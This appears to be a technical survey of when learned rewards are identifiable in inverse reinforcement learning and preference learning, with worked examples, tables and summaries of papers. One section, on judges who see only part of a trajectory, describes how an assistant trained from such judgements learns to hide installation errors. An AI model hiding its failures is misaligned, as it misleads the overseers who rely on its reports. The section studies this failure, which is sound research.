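In the fourth row, the environment determines how much is free besides the scale of the reward. If an agent has one state and two actions with rewards 1 and 1 + γ, the judge is indifferent between taking the first action twice and taking the second once, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. If the agent receives one positive reward and then nothing forever, any positive value for that reward fits the judge's preferences.

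### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

People might not compare fragments by adding up their rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every step has reward −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One fragment takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away. Both have return −2, but most people would probably prefer the first.

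*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* explains this with regret. The regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the amount the action loses compared with the best one available, where V* and Q* are the values for an agent that maximises only expected return. The two fragments have regrets of 0 and 4. If a judge's log odds of preferring the first equal the difference in regret, the judge prefers it with probability 0.98. In a delivery task on a grid, this model predicted people's choices better than the model based on returns. It assumes that judges recognise good decisions, which is less plausible where they lack expertise.

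Comparisons of single steps by regret determine the advantage Q*(s,a) − V*(s) exactly, since its largest value in each state is 0. But the advantage determines the reward only up to potential shaping. With an infinite horizon, this leaves one free number per state, as many as demonstrations leave. For the robot with γ = 0.9, the rewards (0, −1, 2, 0) and (0, 17, 0, −20) both give advantages of −1.7 for staying at the dock, −4.7 for leaving the field and 0 for the other two actions. The paper that proposed the regret model nevertheless proves it "identifiable", under a definition that requires only that the judgements determine the set of optimal policies.

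Regret also does not depend on luck. Someone who judges by regret is indifferent between reaching the harbour and reaching the market by the same road, if the agent then acts optimally in both cases. So when transitions are random, only judgements of outcomes, rather than decisions, are sure to determine the return of every trajectory.

An observer who assumes that judgements are based on returns, when they are based on regret, will mistake the advantage for the reward. Knox and colleagues show that the optimal policies stay the same if the observer learns the advantage exactly. The best action in each state then has reward 0 and all others have negative rewards, so the agent does best by always taking the best action. However, comparisons of fragments of equal length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every learned value. In a task that ends at a goal, values that are all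 0.5 too high would reward an agent for going round in circles.

### Judges who see only part of a trajectory

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a judge who sees only part of each trajectory. The judge forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced the observations and compares expected returns under that belief.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that a failed installation has return −5, whether or not the assistant hides the error, and leaving the system untouched has return 0. When no error appears, the judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant has hidden a failure, and so values the outcome at −0.5. An observer who treats the judge's values as the true returns will infer that hiding a failure has a return 4.5 higher than showing it. An agent trained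 on this inferred return would learn to hide its errors.

An observer who knows the judge's belief can do better, but may still not learn the returns. The comparisons give one equation,

0.9 G(untouched) + 0.1 G(hidden failure) − G(visible failure) = 4.5,

for two unknown differences between returns. If the observer also knows that hiding an error has no value or cost in itself, the two failures have the same return, and leaving the system untouched is worth exactly 5 more than either.

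Lang and colleagues show that, in general, such judgements determine returns up to a constant and an element of a linear space, which they call the ambiguity. This space sometimes contains only zero, but it can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies. For rewards, we can replace the path matrix M with BM, where each row of B contains the judge's beliefs after one sequence of observations. If β and B are known, the comparisons determine the rewards up to a constant exactly when BM has full rank. Each row of BM lists the visits the judge expects, so an observer who relies on a judge who sees too little is in much the same position as an observer who watches an agent in a random environment.

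### When every state is a full history

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is all the text so far, the model never revisits a state, and the process is a tree.

A tree with two actions and three steps has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 states in which the agent acts, and therefore 14 state-action pairs, but only 8 trajectories. Each trajectory ends in a pair that no other trajectory contains, so the path matrix has rank 8. Ratings leave 14 − 8 = 6 free numbers in the reward. Comparisons leave 7, because they don't determine the constant added to every trajectory's return. Demonstrations by a maximum-entropy agent also leave 7, since transitions are deterministic and there is one starting state. The model is weakly but not strongly identifiable.

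The seven free numbers correspond to the seven states. At the root, we can add any amount to the rewards of both actions. At each of the other six, we can add any amount to the reward of the action that leads there and subtract it from the rewards of both actions that follow, because these changes cancel when γ = 1. Longer texts only add more states of this kind. With b possible tokens, one in b of the reward numbers is free. Even when b is in the tens of thousands, so that this fraction is small, the free numbers affect every step before the last. From comparisons of finished texts, we can learn the difference in reward between two tokens in the same state only if they are final tokens.

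A judge would need to compare fragments, or the observer would need to assume that different histories share rewards. For example, if the reward depended only on the current token, the tree would have two unknown rewards, and comparing a text with three x's to one with two would give the difference between those rewards.

### Rewards for single tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, study this tree to explain direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward. The aim is a policy π with a high return that also stays close to a reference model π_ref. It is the policy of a maximum-entropy agent that receives an extra reward of λ log π_ref(a|s) for each token. The method adjusts π until the sums of

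r(s,a) = λ log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

along the texts explain the judge's comparisons.

This formula assigns a reward to every token. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any token rewards behind the comparisons, some reward of this form explains the comparisons equally well. They also show that it equals the original reward plus a shaping term, as the advantage does. In the small tree, π is a probability distribution in each of the seven states, so the average of exp(r(s,a)/λ) under the reference model must be 1 in each state. These seven conditions determine the seven free numbers. But the conditions come from the method, and the judge's comparisons provide no evidence for them.

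Suppose a text has return 2 if it begins with y, y and return 0 otherwise, with λ = 1. Three rewards that explain the same comparisons are:

| Reward | First y | Second y | Third token | Return of a good text | Return of any other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Formula, reference model chooses x and y equally often | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.95 |
| Formula, same but it chooses y after y 98 per cent of the time | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.58 | −1.42 |

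The gap between good and other texts is 2 in every row, and the judge's judgments are the same throughout. In the last row, the second token gets almost no credit because the reference model would nearly always have produced it anyway.

The formula can still help find mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise posts from Reddit. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000, and turned the entry-level job into a management position. The token rewards changed mainly at the two false statements. This makes sense because the formula gives low rewards where the expected return falls, and a false statement lowers it. The evidence is a handful of examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

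For real texts, token rewards also depend on how the network generalises, because a new text consists mostly of histories that no judge has seen. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer changes the score of another, using terms that compare the two answers token by token.

People's judgements of unfinished texts could supply the missing information, but only if they assess what the text has achieved so far. Someone who sees half a proof is likely to consider whether it can still succeed. The change in that judgement from one step to the next measures how much the step improved the proof's prospects, which is again the reward plus a shaping term.

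## When is a weakly identified reward good enough to use?

Even when demonstrations or judgements leave part of the reward undetermined, that part may not matter for the intended use. Choosing a good policy for the environment where the observer collected the data requires knowing less about the reward than predicting what the agent will do in a new environment. Policy, trajectory and state-action equivalence each provide a different guarantee.

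### Three guarantees

Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one and d = r̂ − r. If replacing r by r̂ shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, r̂ ranks all the policies correctly. So to prove each guarantee, we show that the expected value of d(τ), the return of trajectory τ under d, is the same for every policy.

Suppose r and r̂ are policy equivalent and the process stays the same. Then d has the form of potential shaping and, as we saw earlier, the expected return of every policy, not just the demonstrator's, shifts by the same amount. We can therefore use r̂ to find a policy with a higher expected return than that of a demonstrator who chooses actions partly at random.

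The guarantee covers only average returns. In the fork-in-the-road example, the undetectable change in the reward alters returns by +1 or −9 on the left road and by +9 or −1 on the right road, with a mean of zero on both. If all the true rewards are zero, neither road is risky, but a planner who uses r̂ and wants to avoid the worst outcome will take the right road.

Changing the transition probabilities can also make the average error nonzero. Suppose that after a flood, the left road leads to the harbour only half the time. The altered reward r̂ subtracts 9 for taking the left road and adds 10 at the harbour, so its average error on that road is now −9 + 5 = −4. The right road still has an average error of zero, so r̂ undervalues the left road by 4 relative to the right.

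Trajectory equivalence rules this out because it means that d(τ) = c(s_0) on every trajectory that was feasible in the original process. If the new transition probabilities create no new trajectories, and the starting states, horizon and discount factor stay the same, then policies can produce only trajectories that were already feasible. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, the average of c(s_0), so the ranking is still correct.

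However, the extra guarantee adds nothing in a deterministic environment, because each action before the last decision has one successor, and sending the agent anywhere else would create a new trajectory. The guarantee is useful only when transitions are random. In that case, comparing whole trajectories establishes trajectory equivalence, but demonstrations may not.

If r and r̂ are state-action equivalent, replacing r with r̂ shifts the returns of all trajectories of the same length by the same amount. The shift is still equal across trajectories if the transitions, starting states, horizon and discount factor change, as long as all trajectories in the new process have the same length.

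For a maximum-entropy agent, a reward must be identified at least up to state-action equivalence to be good enough for every possible environment. One environment that shows this is a ring of states in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the others move it to the next state. Cao and colleagues' result for agents that can wait at the start implies that this environment is strongly identifiable when γ > 0 and the horizon is long enough, so two rewards that are not state-action equivalent lead to different behaviour in it.

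| r and r̂ are | r̂ ranks policies correctly under | The guarantee no longer applies if |
|---|---|---|
| policy equivalent | the original transitions, starting states and horizon | the probability of some outcome changes |
| trajectory equivalent | any transition probabilities that create no new trajectories, with the same starting states and horizon | a new trajectory becomes possible |
| state-action equivalent | any transitions, starting states and horizon | trajectories differ in length |

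### Two rooms with different doors

In the original two-room example, x and y both moved the agent to the other room. Now x keeps the agent in its current room and y moves it to the other. The agent starts in A and makes five decisions, with γ = 1. The true reward for x is still 1 in A and 2 in B, and the true reward for y is still 0 in both rooms. The learned reward r̂ is again 5 higher than the true reward in A and 5 lower in B.

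| Plan | Return under r | Return under r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| switch at once, then remain in B | 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 − 4 × 3 = −7 |
| remain in A | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 6 = 30 |

The first plan is best under r and the second is best under r̂, so a planner who trusts r̂ earns 5 instead of 8. With the old doors, every trajectory of five decisions from A made three in A and two in B, so all returns shifted by 5. Now the agent decides how to divide its time between A and B, so the shift ranges from −15 to +25.

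Predictions made from r̂ are as bad as plans made from it. With λ = 1, a maximum-entropy agent with reward r switches at its first decision with probability 0.63, but an observer using r̂ would predict a probability of about 6 in a million.

A less extreme reward can lead to the same mistake. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the choice probabilities, used as a reward with λ = 1, always reproduces the observed behaviour. In the old rooms, this reward is −0.31 for x and −1.31 for y in A, and −0.13 for x and −2.13 for y in B. With the new doors, staying in A then returns −1.57 and switching at once returns −1.82, so the planner again stays in the wrong room.

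Rawat and Rust describe a similar failure in a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by adversarial imitation failed completely when two of its legs were disabled. The imitation method's reward signal depends on how the body moved during training. With a reward learned by the adversarial method that separates reward from shaping, the ant developed a new crawling gait.

### A preference that appears only with control

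In the uniformly random environment, an agent that receives c everywhere behaves exactly like one that receives c + 10 in the special state S and c elsewhere. Their rewards are policy equivalent, but this equivalence is of very little use here because the agent cannot influence its next state, so all policies have the same expected return.

Now suppose action 1 leads to S and action 2 leads to the ordinary state O. When γ = λ = 1 and the agents start in O with two decisions to make, the first agent still chooses action 1 half the time, while the second chooses it with probability 0.99995. The preference shows even if the agents have only slight control over reaching S. If action 1 raises the chance of reaching S from 0.5 to 0.6, the second agent expects to gain 1 from it and chooses it with probability 0.73.

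The new environment creates no new trajectories, so a judge's comparisons of the old ones would have been enough to predict this difference.

### Testing a particular change

An observer who wants to predict behaviour in one new environment needs a guarantee only for that environment. Let K_old contain the reward differences that leave behaviour unchanged in every environment observed so far, and let K_new contain those that leave it unchanged in the new one. If R contains every reward, the old data determine the new behaviour exactly when K_old is contained in K_new. This is because rewards that fit the old data differ by elements of K_old, and two of them predict the same new behaviour only if their difference is also in K_new.

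For a finite horizon, the kernel test gives a basis of K_old, and we can check whether each basis function solves the potential-shaping equations of the new environment. In the two-room example, the function that is 1 in A and 0 in B belongs to K_old but not to K_new once the agent can remain or switch, so the check detects the failure.

Rolland and colleagues prove the infinite-horizon version for two observed agents and a third environment. Their matrix test requires that adding the third environment raise the rank by exactly the number of states, which means that watching an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

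One experiment used a grid where wind pushes the agent and the state includes the wind's direction, for 400 states in all. The agent cannot affect the wind, so no number of experts can identify the reward up to a constant. Adding experts who faced different wind distributions narrowed down the possible rewards, but experts beyond the fourth added nothing. The learned reward still differed from the true one, yet it produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced.

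A second example is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The model has 400 states and 20 actions. The two observed environments differed only in the volatility of productivity, 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed for identification, which left 248 free numbers in the reward. The test nevertheless showed that the data determined the firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6.

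A similar result covers changes in the discount factor. If one action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions, observing two agents with different discount factors in the same environment is enough to determine behaviour at any third discount factor. Rolland and colleagues found that this also worked on a grid, even though its edges prevent the matrices from commuting exactly.

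### Tolls and taxes

Economists call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual. According to Rawat and Rust, Kalouptsidi and co-workers found in 2021 that important classes of counterfactuals are robust to ambiguity in the reward.

A payment of known size is one case where we can see why. If we add the same payment to r and r̂, their difference is still d. If d leaves behaviour unchanged in the original environment, it also does so with the payment. Suppose the agent in the original two rooms must pay a toll of 1 for taking x in B. Under either reward, the gap between x and y there falls from 2 to 1, and the probability of x falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

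To predict the effect of a percentage tax, by contrast, the observer has to know the level of the reward, which even strong identifiability doesn't provide. Halving the reward for x in A lowers it from 1 to 0.5 under r, so the agent takes x with probability 0.62. Under r̂, the reward for x falls from 6 to 3 while the reward for y stays at 5, so the probability is 0.12.

### Small changes in the environment

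A reward learned in one environment may not predict behaviour exactly, even in very similar environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies infinite-horizon problems with limits on how often the agent may do certain things. It shows that, for a maximum-entropy agent, the data determine behaviour under all nearby transition probabilities and all possible limits only if they determine the reward up to a constant. However small the neighbourhood, it contains two environments that together reveal, through the agent's behaviour, any difference between rewards other than a constant. If there is more than one state and the reward is unrestricted, watching an agent in a single environment is therefore never enough to predict its behaviour exactly in all these cases.

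Approximate predictions are more feasible than exact ones. In the original two rooms, suppose x now fails to move the agent with probability ε, while y always moves it. Suppose also that r̂(A) = r(A) + a and r̂(B) = r(B) − a, with a > 0. With two decisions from A and γ = 1, r̂ overestimates the expected return of starting with x by 2aε and gives the correct expected return for starting with y. For a = 5 and ε = 0.01, the error is 0.1. But behaviour in the original rooms puts no limit on a, so the observer has to bound the rewards in some other way.

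In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove a general bound on the loss from using a learned reward in another environment. The bound depends on how well the reward explains the demonstrations, how far apart two admissible rewards can be, and how different the environments are. They measure the difference between environments by the angles between the spaces of undetectable reward differences.

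The same angles matter when an observer combines two environments to identify the reward. Even if the two spaces share only the constant functions, they may otherwise be nearly parallel. A large error in the reward may then hardly affect behaviour in either environment.

Their example has states 0 and 1, with a reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. For any positive β, the policies from the two environments together identify the reward up to a constant. Yet the reward with its sign reversed explains the first policy perfectly and the second almost perfectly.

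In a third environment, state 0 always leads to state 1, where the agent can stay or leave. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the agent leaves state 1 with probability 0.34 under the true reward and 0.64 under the reversed reward.

For two observed environments, the bound on the loss in any other environment shrinks as the angle between the two spaces grows. A test of this used a grid with a north wind for one expert and an east wind for the other. The probability that the wind pushed the agent one cell further ranged from 0.01 to 1. Stronger wind gave a larger angle, and the learned reward then worked better both in a south wind and in still air with the meanings of the actions shifted.

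The bound is too loose to use as a forecast. For the maximum-entropy agent, it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward divided by λ(1 − γ). With rewards of at most 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 500 million.

### When the demonstrator obeys a limit

A limit on the demonstrator's behaviour can leave even more of the reward unidentified. The 2023 paper gives the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and may take the better one at most three-quarters of the time. The limit lowers the probability of the better action from 0.88 to 0.75. An observer unaware of the limit would infer a gap of 1.1 between the rewards, while one who knows about it learns only that the gap is at least 1.1.

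The experiment in that paper uses a grid of 36 cells, two of which carry a reward. The agent may spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two restricted regions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour fitted rewards to the expert's exact behaviour, then removed these limits. Each loss below is the shortfall in the agent's true objective, which includes entropy, averaged over discounted time.

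| Limits during fitting | Cells that may carry a reward | Loss with limits | Loss without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| included | 20 on the boundary | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| included | all 36 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| ignored | 20 on the boundary | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| ignored | all 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

When the fitting ignored the limits, the more flexible reward matched the original behaviour better but did worse in the new setting. It could match the expert's avoidance of the restricted regions by assigning them low values, which remained after the limits were removed. A good fit in the original environment is therefore poor evidence that a reward will transfer.

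### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can choose the environments may be able to remove the ambiguity before it matters. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who acts optimally in many tasks. The person's reward in each task is the sum of an unknown reward θ(s), which is the same in every task, and a known reward specific to that task. They prove that two candidates for θ give the same optimal policies in all tasks exactly when they differ by a constant, and they call any remaining ambiguity "merely representational and of no real consequence".

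The identification method also shows why the difference must be constant. In every state, the person can either stay forever or move permanently to a reference state, whose value we set to 0. If the task adds R(s) to state s, the person stays when θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves when the sum is negative. Two candidates that disagree about θ(s) therefore predict different choices for some R(s).

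By adjusting R(s) after each task, the observer can use each new task to halve the range of possible values of θ(s) for all states at once. If θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find it to within 0.01. The known payments make up for the absence of random choices because the observer can learn from them how large a payment it takes to change the person's choice.

When the observer cannot choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues instead limit the number of mistakes. The learner keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. If the resulting policy is worse than the best by more than ε, the person demonstrates an optimal policy, which rules out about half the region. With d unknown rewards, the number of such mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε). A learner can therefore act well in most tasks without ever identifying the reward.

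*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) applies this idea to maximum-entropy agents with a finite horizon and a fixed set of environments. The learner tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The paper reports that this method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. If part of the reward doesn't affect behaviour in any environment in the set, more demonstrations won't help identify that part, and the learned reward may cause errors in other environments.

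### What does the agent value?

People also learn rewards to understand an agent. Many statements about its values set a weighted sum of rewards equal to a number, Σ w(s,a) r(s,a) = c, as in r(B, x) − r(B, y) = 2. Replacing r by r̂ changes the sum by Σ w(s,a) d(s,a), so the statement stays true if this change is zero for every undetectable d.

In the original two rooms, d can be one constant in A and a different constant in B, but strong identifiability would require the two constants to be equal.

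| Statement about r | Survives weak identification? | Survives strong identification? |
|---|---|---|
| In B, x is worth 2 more than y | yes | yes |
| The gap between x and y is twice as large in B as in A | yes | yes |
| x is worth 1 more in B than in A | no | yes |
| The reward for x in B is positive | no | no |

A map that colours each state by its learned reward encourages comparisons like the one in the third row. For r̂, the map would show A as attractive and B as repellent, although the agent prefers B under r. An observer should check that the comparison holds for every reward that fits, or give the range of values that fit. For example, if all rewards in the two rooms lie between −3 and 3, x could be worth anywhere from 4 less to 5 more in B than in A.

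Weak identification also doesn't distinguish means from ends. The robot that runs forever with γ = 0.9 behaves the same whether it is rewarded for being in the field or receives a reward of 17 for driving there. An observer can infer that the robot will accept a loss on the trip to obtain what follows, but not that the drive itself is rewarding.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing a learned reward with a known one value by value would count harmless differences as errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores potential shaping and positive rescaling. EPIC subtracts suitable averages from each reward to remove the shaping, then measures the correlation between the results. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

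STARC, a later family of distances by Skalse and co-workers, uses the environment's transition probabilities, which EPIC does not. STARC distances also do not change when reward is redistributed among the possible next states, as long as the average for each state and action stays the same.

The EPIC distance between the two rewards in the two-room example is 0.74 if γ = 0.9 and all states, actions and next states have equal weight. The STARC distance is zero with the original doors, because the difference between the rewards is potential shaping under those transitions. With the doors that let the agent remain or switch, the difference is no longer potential shaping, and the STARC distance is positive. A STARC distance of zero therefore does not indicate how well a reward will transfer to a different environment.

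Ignoring the scale of a reward is harmless for an agent that maximises expected return, but not for a maximum-entropy agent, which acts less randomly when its reward is doubled. Ignoring all shaping is safe only with an infinite horizon or a suitable terminal value. In the robot's environment with γ = 0.9, the STARC distance between (0, −1, 2, 0) and (0, 17, 0, −20) is zero, but a reward-maximising robot with a single decision would stay at the dock under the first reward and drive out under the second.

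## What can be concluded from a finite number of demonstrations?

Identifiability assumes that the observer knows the agent's behaviour exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the observer knows only how often each action appeared in them. Some behaviour may never appear, and small errors in the observed frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The tests for identifiability do not detect either problem.

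### Behaviour that never appears

Suppose the rewards in the original two rooms are five times larger, with λ = γ = 1 as before. Taking x in both rooms now has return 15, and taking x and then y has return 5. The second trajectory is exp(−10) times as likely as the first, so it appears about once in 22,000 demonstrations. An observer with 1,000 demonstrations has a 96 per cent chance of never seeing it.

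If the trajectory appears in none of 1,000 demonstrations, the observer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its probability is below 0.003, and therefore that its return is at least 5.8 lower than that of the best trajectory. But the observer cannot put an upper limit on the gap, because a gap of 20 or a million would explain the demonstrations just as well, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. To measure the gap to within about 0.1, the observer needs the trajectory to appear about 100 times, which takes 2.2 million demonstrations. Each further unit in the gap multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by e, or about 2.7.

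An unseen trajectory is harmless if the observer can work out its return from those of other trajectories. For example, taking y in both rooms is even rarer, but the other three returns determine its return. The observer can work out every unseen return exactly when the observed trajectories' rows of the path matrix have the same rank as the whole matrix. After 1,000 demonstrations, the observer has probably seen only (x, x) and a few cases of (y, x). These give rank 2 instead of 3, so the observer still cannot determine the gap between x and y in room B.

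Statistical results often deal with this problem by assuming that every action has some minimum probability. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) derives such a minimum from a limit on how much the values Q(s,a) can differ within a state. With two actions and a limit of 10λ, the minimum is about one in 22,000.

Their error bound depends on this minimum only through its logarithm, because they weight each squared error by how often the agent takes the action. An error of 5 in the observer's estimate for an action that the agent takes once in 22,000 decisions adds only about 0.001 to the weighted error. A small weighted error therefore shows that the estimated reward is accurate for the actions the agent usually takes, but it may be inaccurate for the others.

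### Small errors that grow

Even when the observer sees every action often, the equations for the reward may be ill-conditioned, in which case Cao and colleagues' ratio of singular values is large. Suppose the robot that makes two decisions leaves the dock with some fixed probability when it chooses "go". The observer wants to know how much more reward the robot gets for staying in the field than for staying at the dock. The true difference is 2.

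| "Go" succeeds | Ratio of singular values | Standard error from 10,000 demonstrations | Demonstrations for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 2.9 | 0.04 | 1,400 |
| 1 time in 10 | 39 | 0.31 | 97,000 |
| 1 time in 100 | 407 | 3.2 | 10 million |

The ratios are for the equations that Cao and colleagues use in their proof for random transitions. The model is strongly identifiable in all three rows, but in the last row, 10,000 demonstrations are not enough to show even which of the two rewards is larger.

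Such an error barely affects predictions about the same robot. If "go" rarely succeeds, overestimating the value of the field by 3 changes the predicted log odds of going by only 0.03. But if someone repairs the wheels, the same error changes them by the full 3.

### Fitting weights to whole demonstrations

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study n independent demonstrations from a maximum-entropy agent with a finite horizon, whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The estimator picks the weights with the smallest loss. The loss for any candidate weights is the highest return a policy can achieve under them, entropy included, minus the average return of the demonstrations. Unless the chosen weights are at the edge of the allowed range, an agent with those weights has the same average features as the demonstrations.

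They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If some weights fit the agent, the difference between the true and predicted distributions of trajectories, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrinks at the same rate. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as many demonstrations improved them by a factor of 10 rather than 100.

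This fast rate is compatible with the last row of the table because the theorem measures errors in the weights by their effect on the loss. Errors in directions that hardly affect behaviour therefore add little to the measured error. To bound the ordinary squared error, we have to divide the theorem's bound by the smallest curvature of the loss, which is tiny in an ill-conditioned problem. The number of demonstrations needed before the theorem applies also grows as this curvature shrinks.

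The theorem assumes that every change in the weights affects behaviour. Under this assumption, the estimate converges to the exact reward, whereas strong identifiability determines the reward only up to a constant. The assumption always fails when every state-action pair has its own feature, because raising all the weights equally adds a constant to the reward and leaves behaviour unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their analysis can be extended to this case by ignoring changes that don't affect behaviour. The target is then only a class of policy-equivalent rewards, which is weaker than strong identification unless the model is strongly identifiable.

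Matching average features gives the same result as maximum likelihood when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, it can be less accurate because the demonstrations' average features depend partly on luck. Suppose "go" succeeds one time in ten, and the observer knows all the robot's rewards except a bonus for any action in the field. Feature matching then estimates the bonus from how often the robot reached the field, while maximum likelihood uses how often it tried. With 10,000 demonstrations, the standard error is 0.81 for feature matching and 0.22 for maximum likelihood, so feature matching needs about 14 times as many demonstrations for the same precision.

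Maximum likelihood also has a drawback, because its loss may have several local minima. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with a single recorded trajectory, where the loss is 1.29 at one reward, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them. A search that only moves downhill can therefore end at the wrong minimum. This cannot happen with the loss for matching averages, which is convex. They leave open whether any method can combine the advantages of both when transitions are random.

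### Choosing one reward from the class

With an infinite horizon, the reward has one free number per state, so a method that returns a single reward has to choose it by some rule. These are the results of three such rules for the robot that runs forever with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1:

| Reward | dock, stay | dock, go | field, stay | field, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.73 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −4.54 |
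| Least squares | −1.88 | −2.26 | 0.06 | −2.56 |
| Average of zero in each state | −0.18 | 0.18 | 1.68 | −1.68 |

All four rewards lead to the same behaviour, but they differ even in whether going out gives the robot less reward than staying at the dock.

Belomestny and colleagues use the least-squares rule. They fit a policy to one long recording of N decisions by penalised maximum likelihood. They then multiply the logarithm of this policy by λ and add the potential shaping that minimises the squared reward, averaged over the states and actions that the agent visits. The robot spends 98 per cent of its decisions staying in the field, so the rule makes the reward for this action close to zero.

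Their guarantee requires the influence of the agent's starting state to fade quickly, so that later parts of the recording provide fresh evidence. If the candidate policies have D parameters and one of them is correct, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to D/N. For a more flexible fit, where m numbers describe the state and Q has smoothness k (roughly, k derivatives), the squared error shrinks as N^(−2k/(2k+m)), apart from logarithmic factors. With k = 2, halving the error takes about 3 times as much data when m = 2 and 11 times as much when m = 10. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent for an observer who already knows the shaping function, so the slow rate is not specific to their method.

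More data bring the estimate closer to the third row of the table, not the first, so the target is weaker than strong identification. The target also depends on the environment, because the rule weights rewards by the agent's visits. Two agents with the same true reward can therefore have different least-squares rewards if they are in different environments, so a difference between the estimates does not show that the true rewards differ.

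### Confidence intervals

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, let the observer fix the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. This generalises the economists' assumption that the reward of one action in each state is known. If the reference policy chooses uniformly and the average is zero, the result for the robot is the last row of the table. When the assumed averages are true, the method recovers the reward exactly, including the constant. When they are only a convention, it recovers one representative of the class, and this is weaker than strong identification.

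The observer can calculate differences in expected return between policies in the same environment from the logarithm of the demonstrated policy.

The method estimates single numbers, such as one of these differences or the average normalised reward for an action. It assumes n independent recordings of equal length from an agent with an infinite horizon, a known discount factor, and action probabilities that all exceed some positive minimum. The observer can estimate the policy and the transitions with flexible machine learning, and a correction removes most of the bias that errors in these estimates would cause. If those errors shrink fast enough, roughly faster than n^(−1/4) for the policy, the error in the final number is approximately normal and shrinks as 1/√n. No regular estimator has a smaller asymptotic variance.

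In a simulation with 10,000 recordings, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value 97 per cent of the time.

van der Laan and colleagues also apply the method to 731 episodes of illness among employed people in a 1987 American survey. On each day, a person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The model predicts that banning visits in the first three days would raise the value of people's choices by 0.38, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.46 (at γ = 0.9). This does not mean that the ban would benefit them. The calculation leaves out the entropy term, or, as economists would interpret it, the hidden reasons that made some people want to see a doctor.

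The confidence intervals also don't account for uncertainty about the assumptions. If working without a visit has reward zero, the estimated reward for staying at home without a visit on the first day is 0.18 for γ = 0.9, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.43. For γ = 0.99 it is 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. Both estimates come from the same data, and only the weight that patients are assumed to give future rewards has changed.

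### Mixtures of demonstrators

So far, one agent has produced all the demonstrations. Now suppose that half the people in a group choose x over y with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.6. If the observer sees one choice from each person, they cannot distinguish the group from one in which everybody chooses x with probability 0.75. With two choices from each person, the observer can tell that the group is mixed, because both choices are x in 58.5 per cent of cases, compared with 56.25 per cent in the uniform group. Three choices from each person are enough to determine both probabilities and the size of each subgroup.

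Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, generalise this to agents that differ in both reward and λ. Their model has K rewards and H values of λ, and each trajectory comes from one combination. The agents have infinite horizons, but the observer sees only part of each trajectory. To remove shaping, Zhu and colleagues require a weighted average of the rewards in each state to be zero. They also give every reward function the same overall size. They prove that the distribution of trajectories then determines the rewards, the values of λ and the share of each combination, if the agent can travel between any two states and each trajectory has at least 2KH|S| − 1 decisions. This number is 3 for one state and two kinds of agent, as in the example, and 199 for the 5 by 5 grid with two rewards and two values of λ. The condition is sufficient, but shorter trajectories may also be enough.

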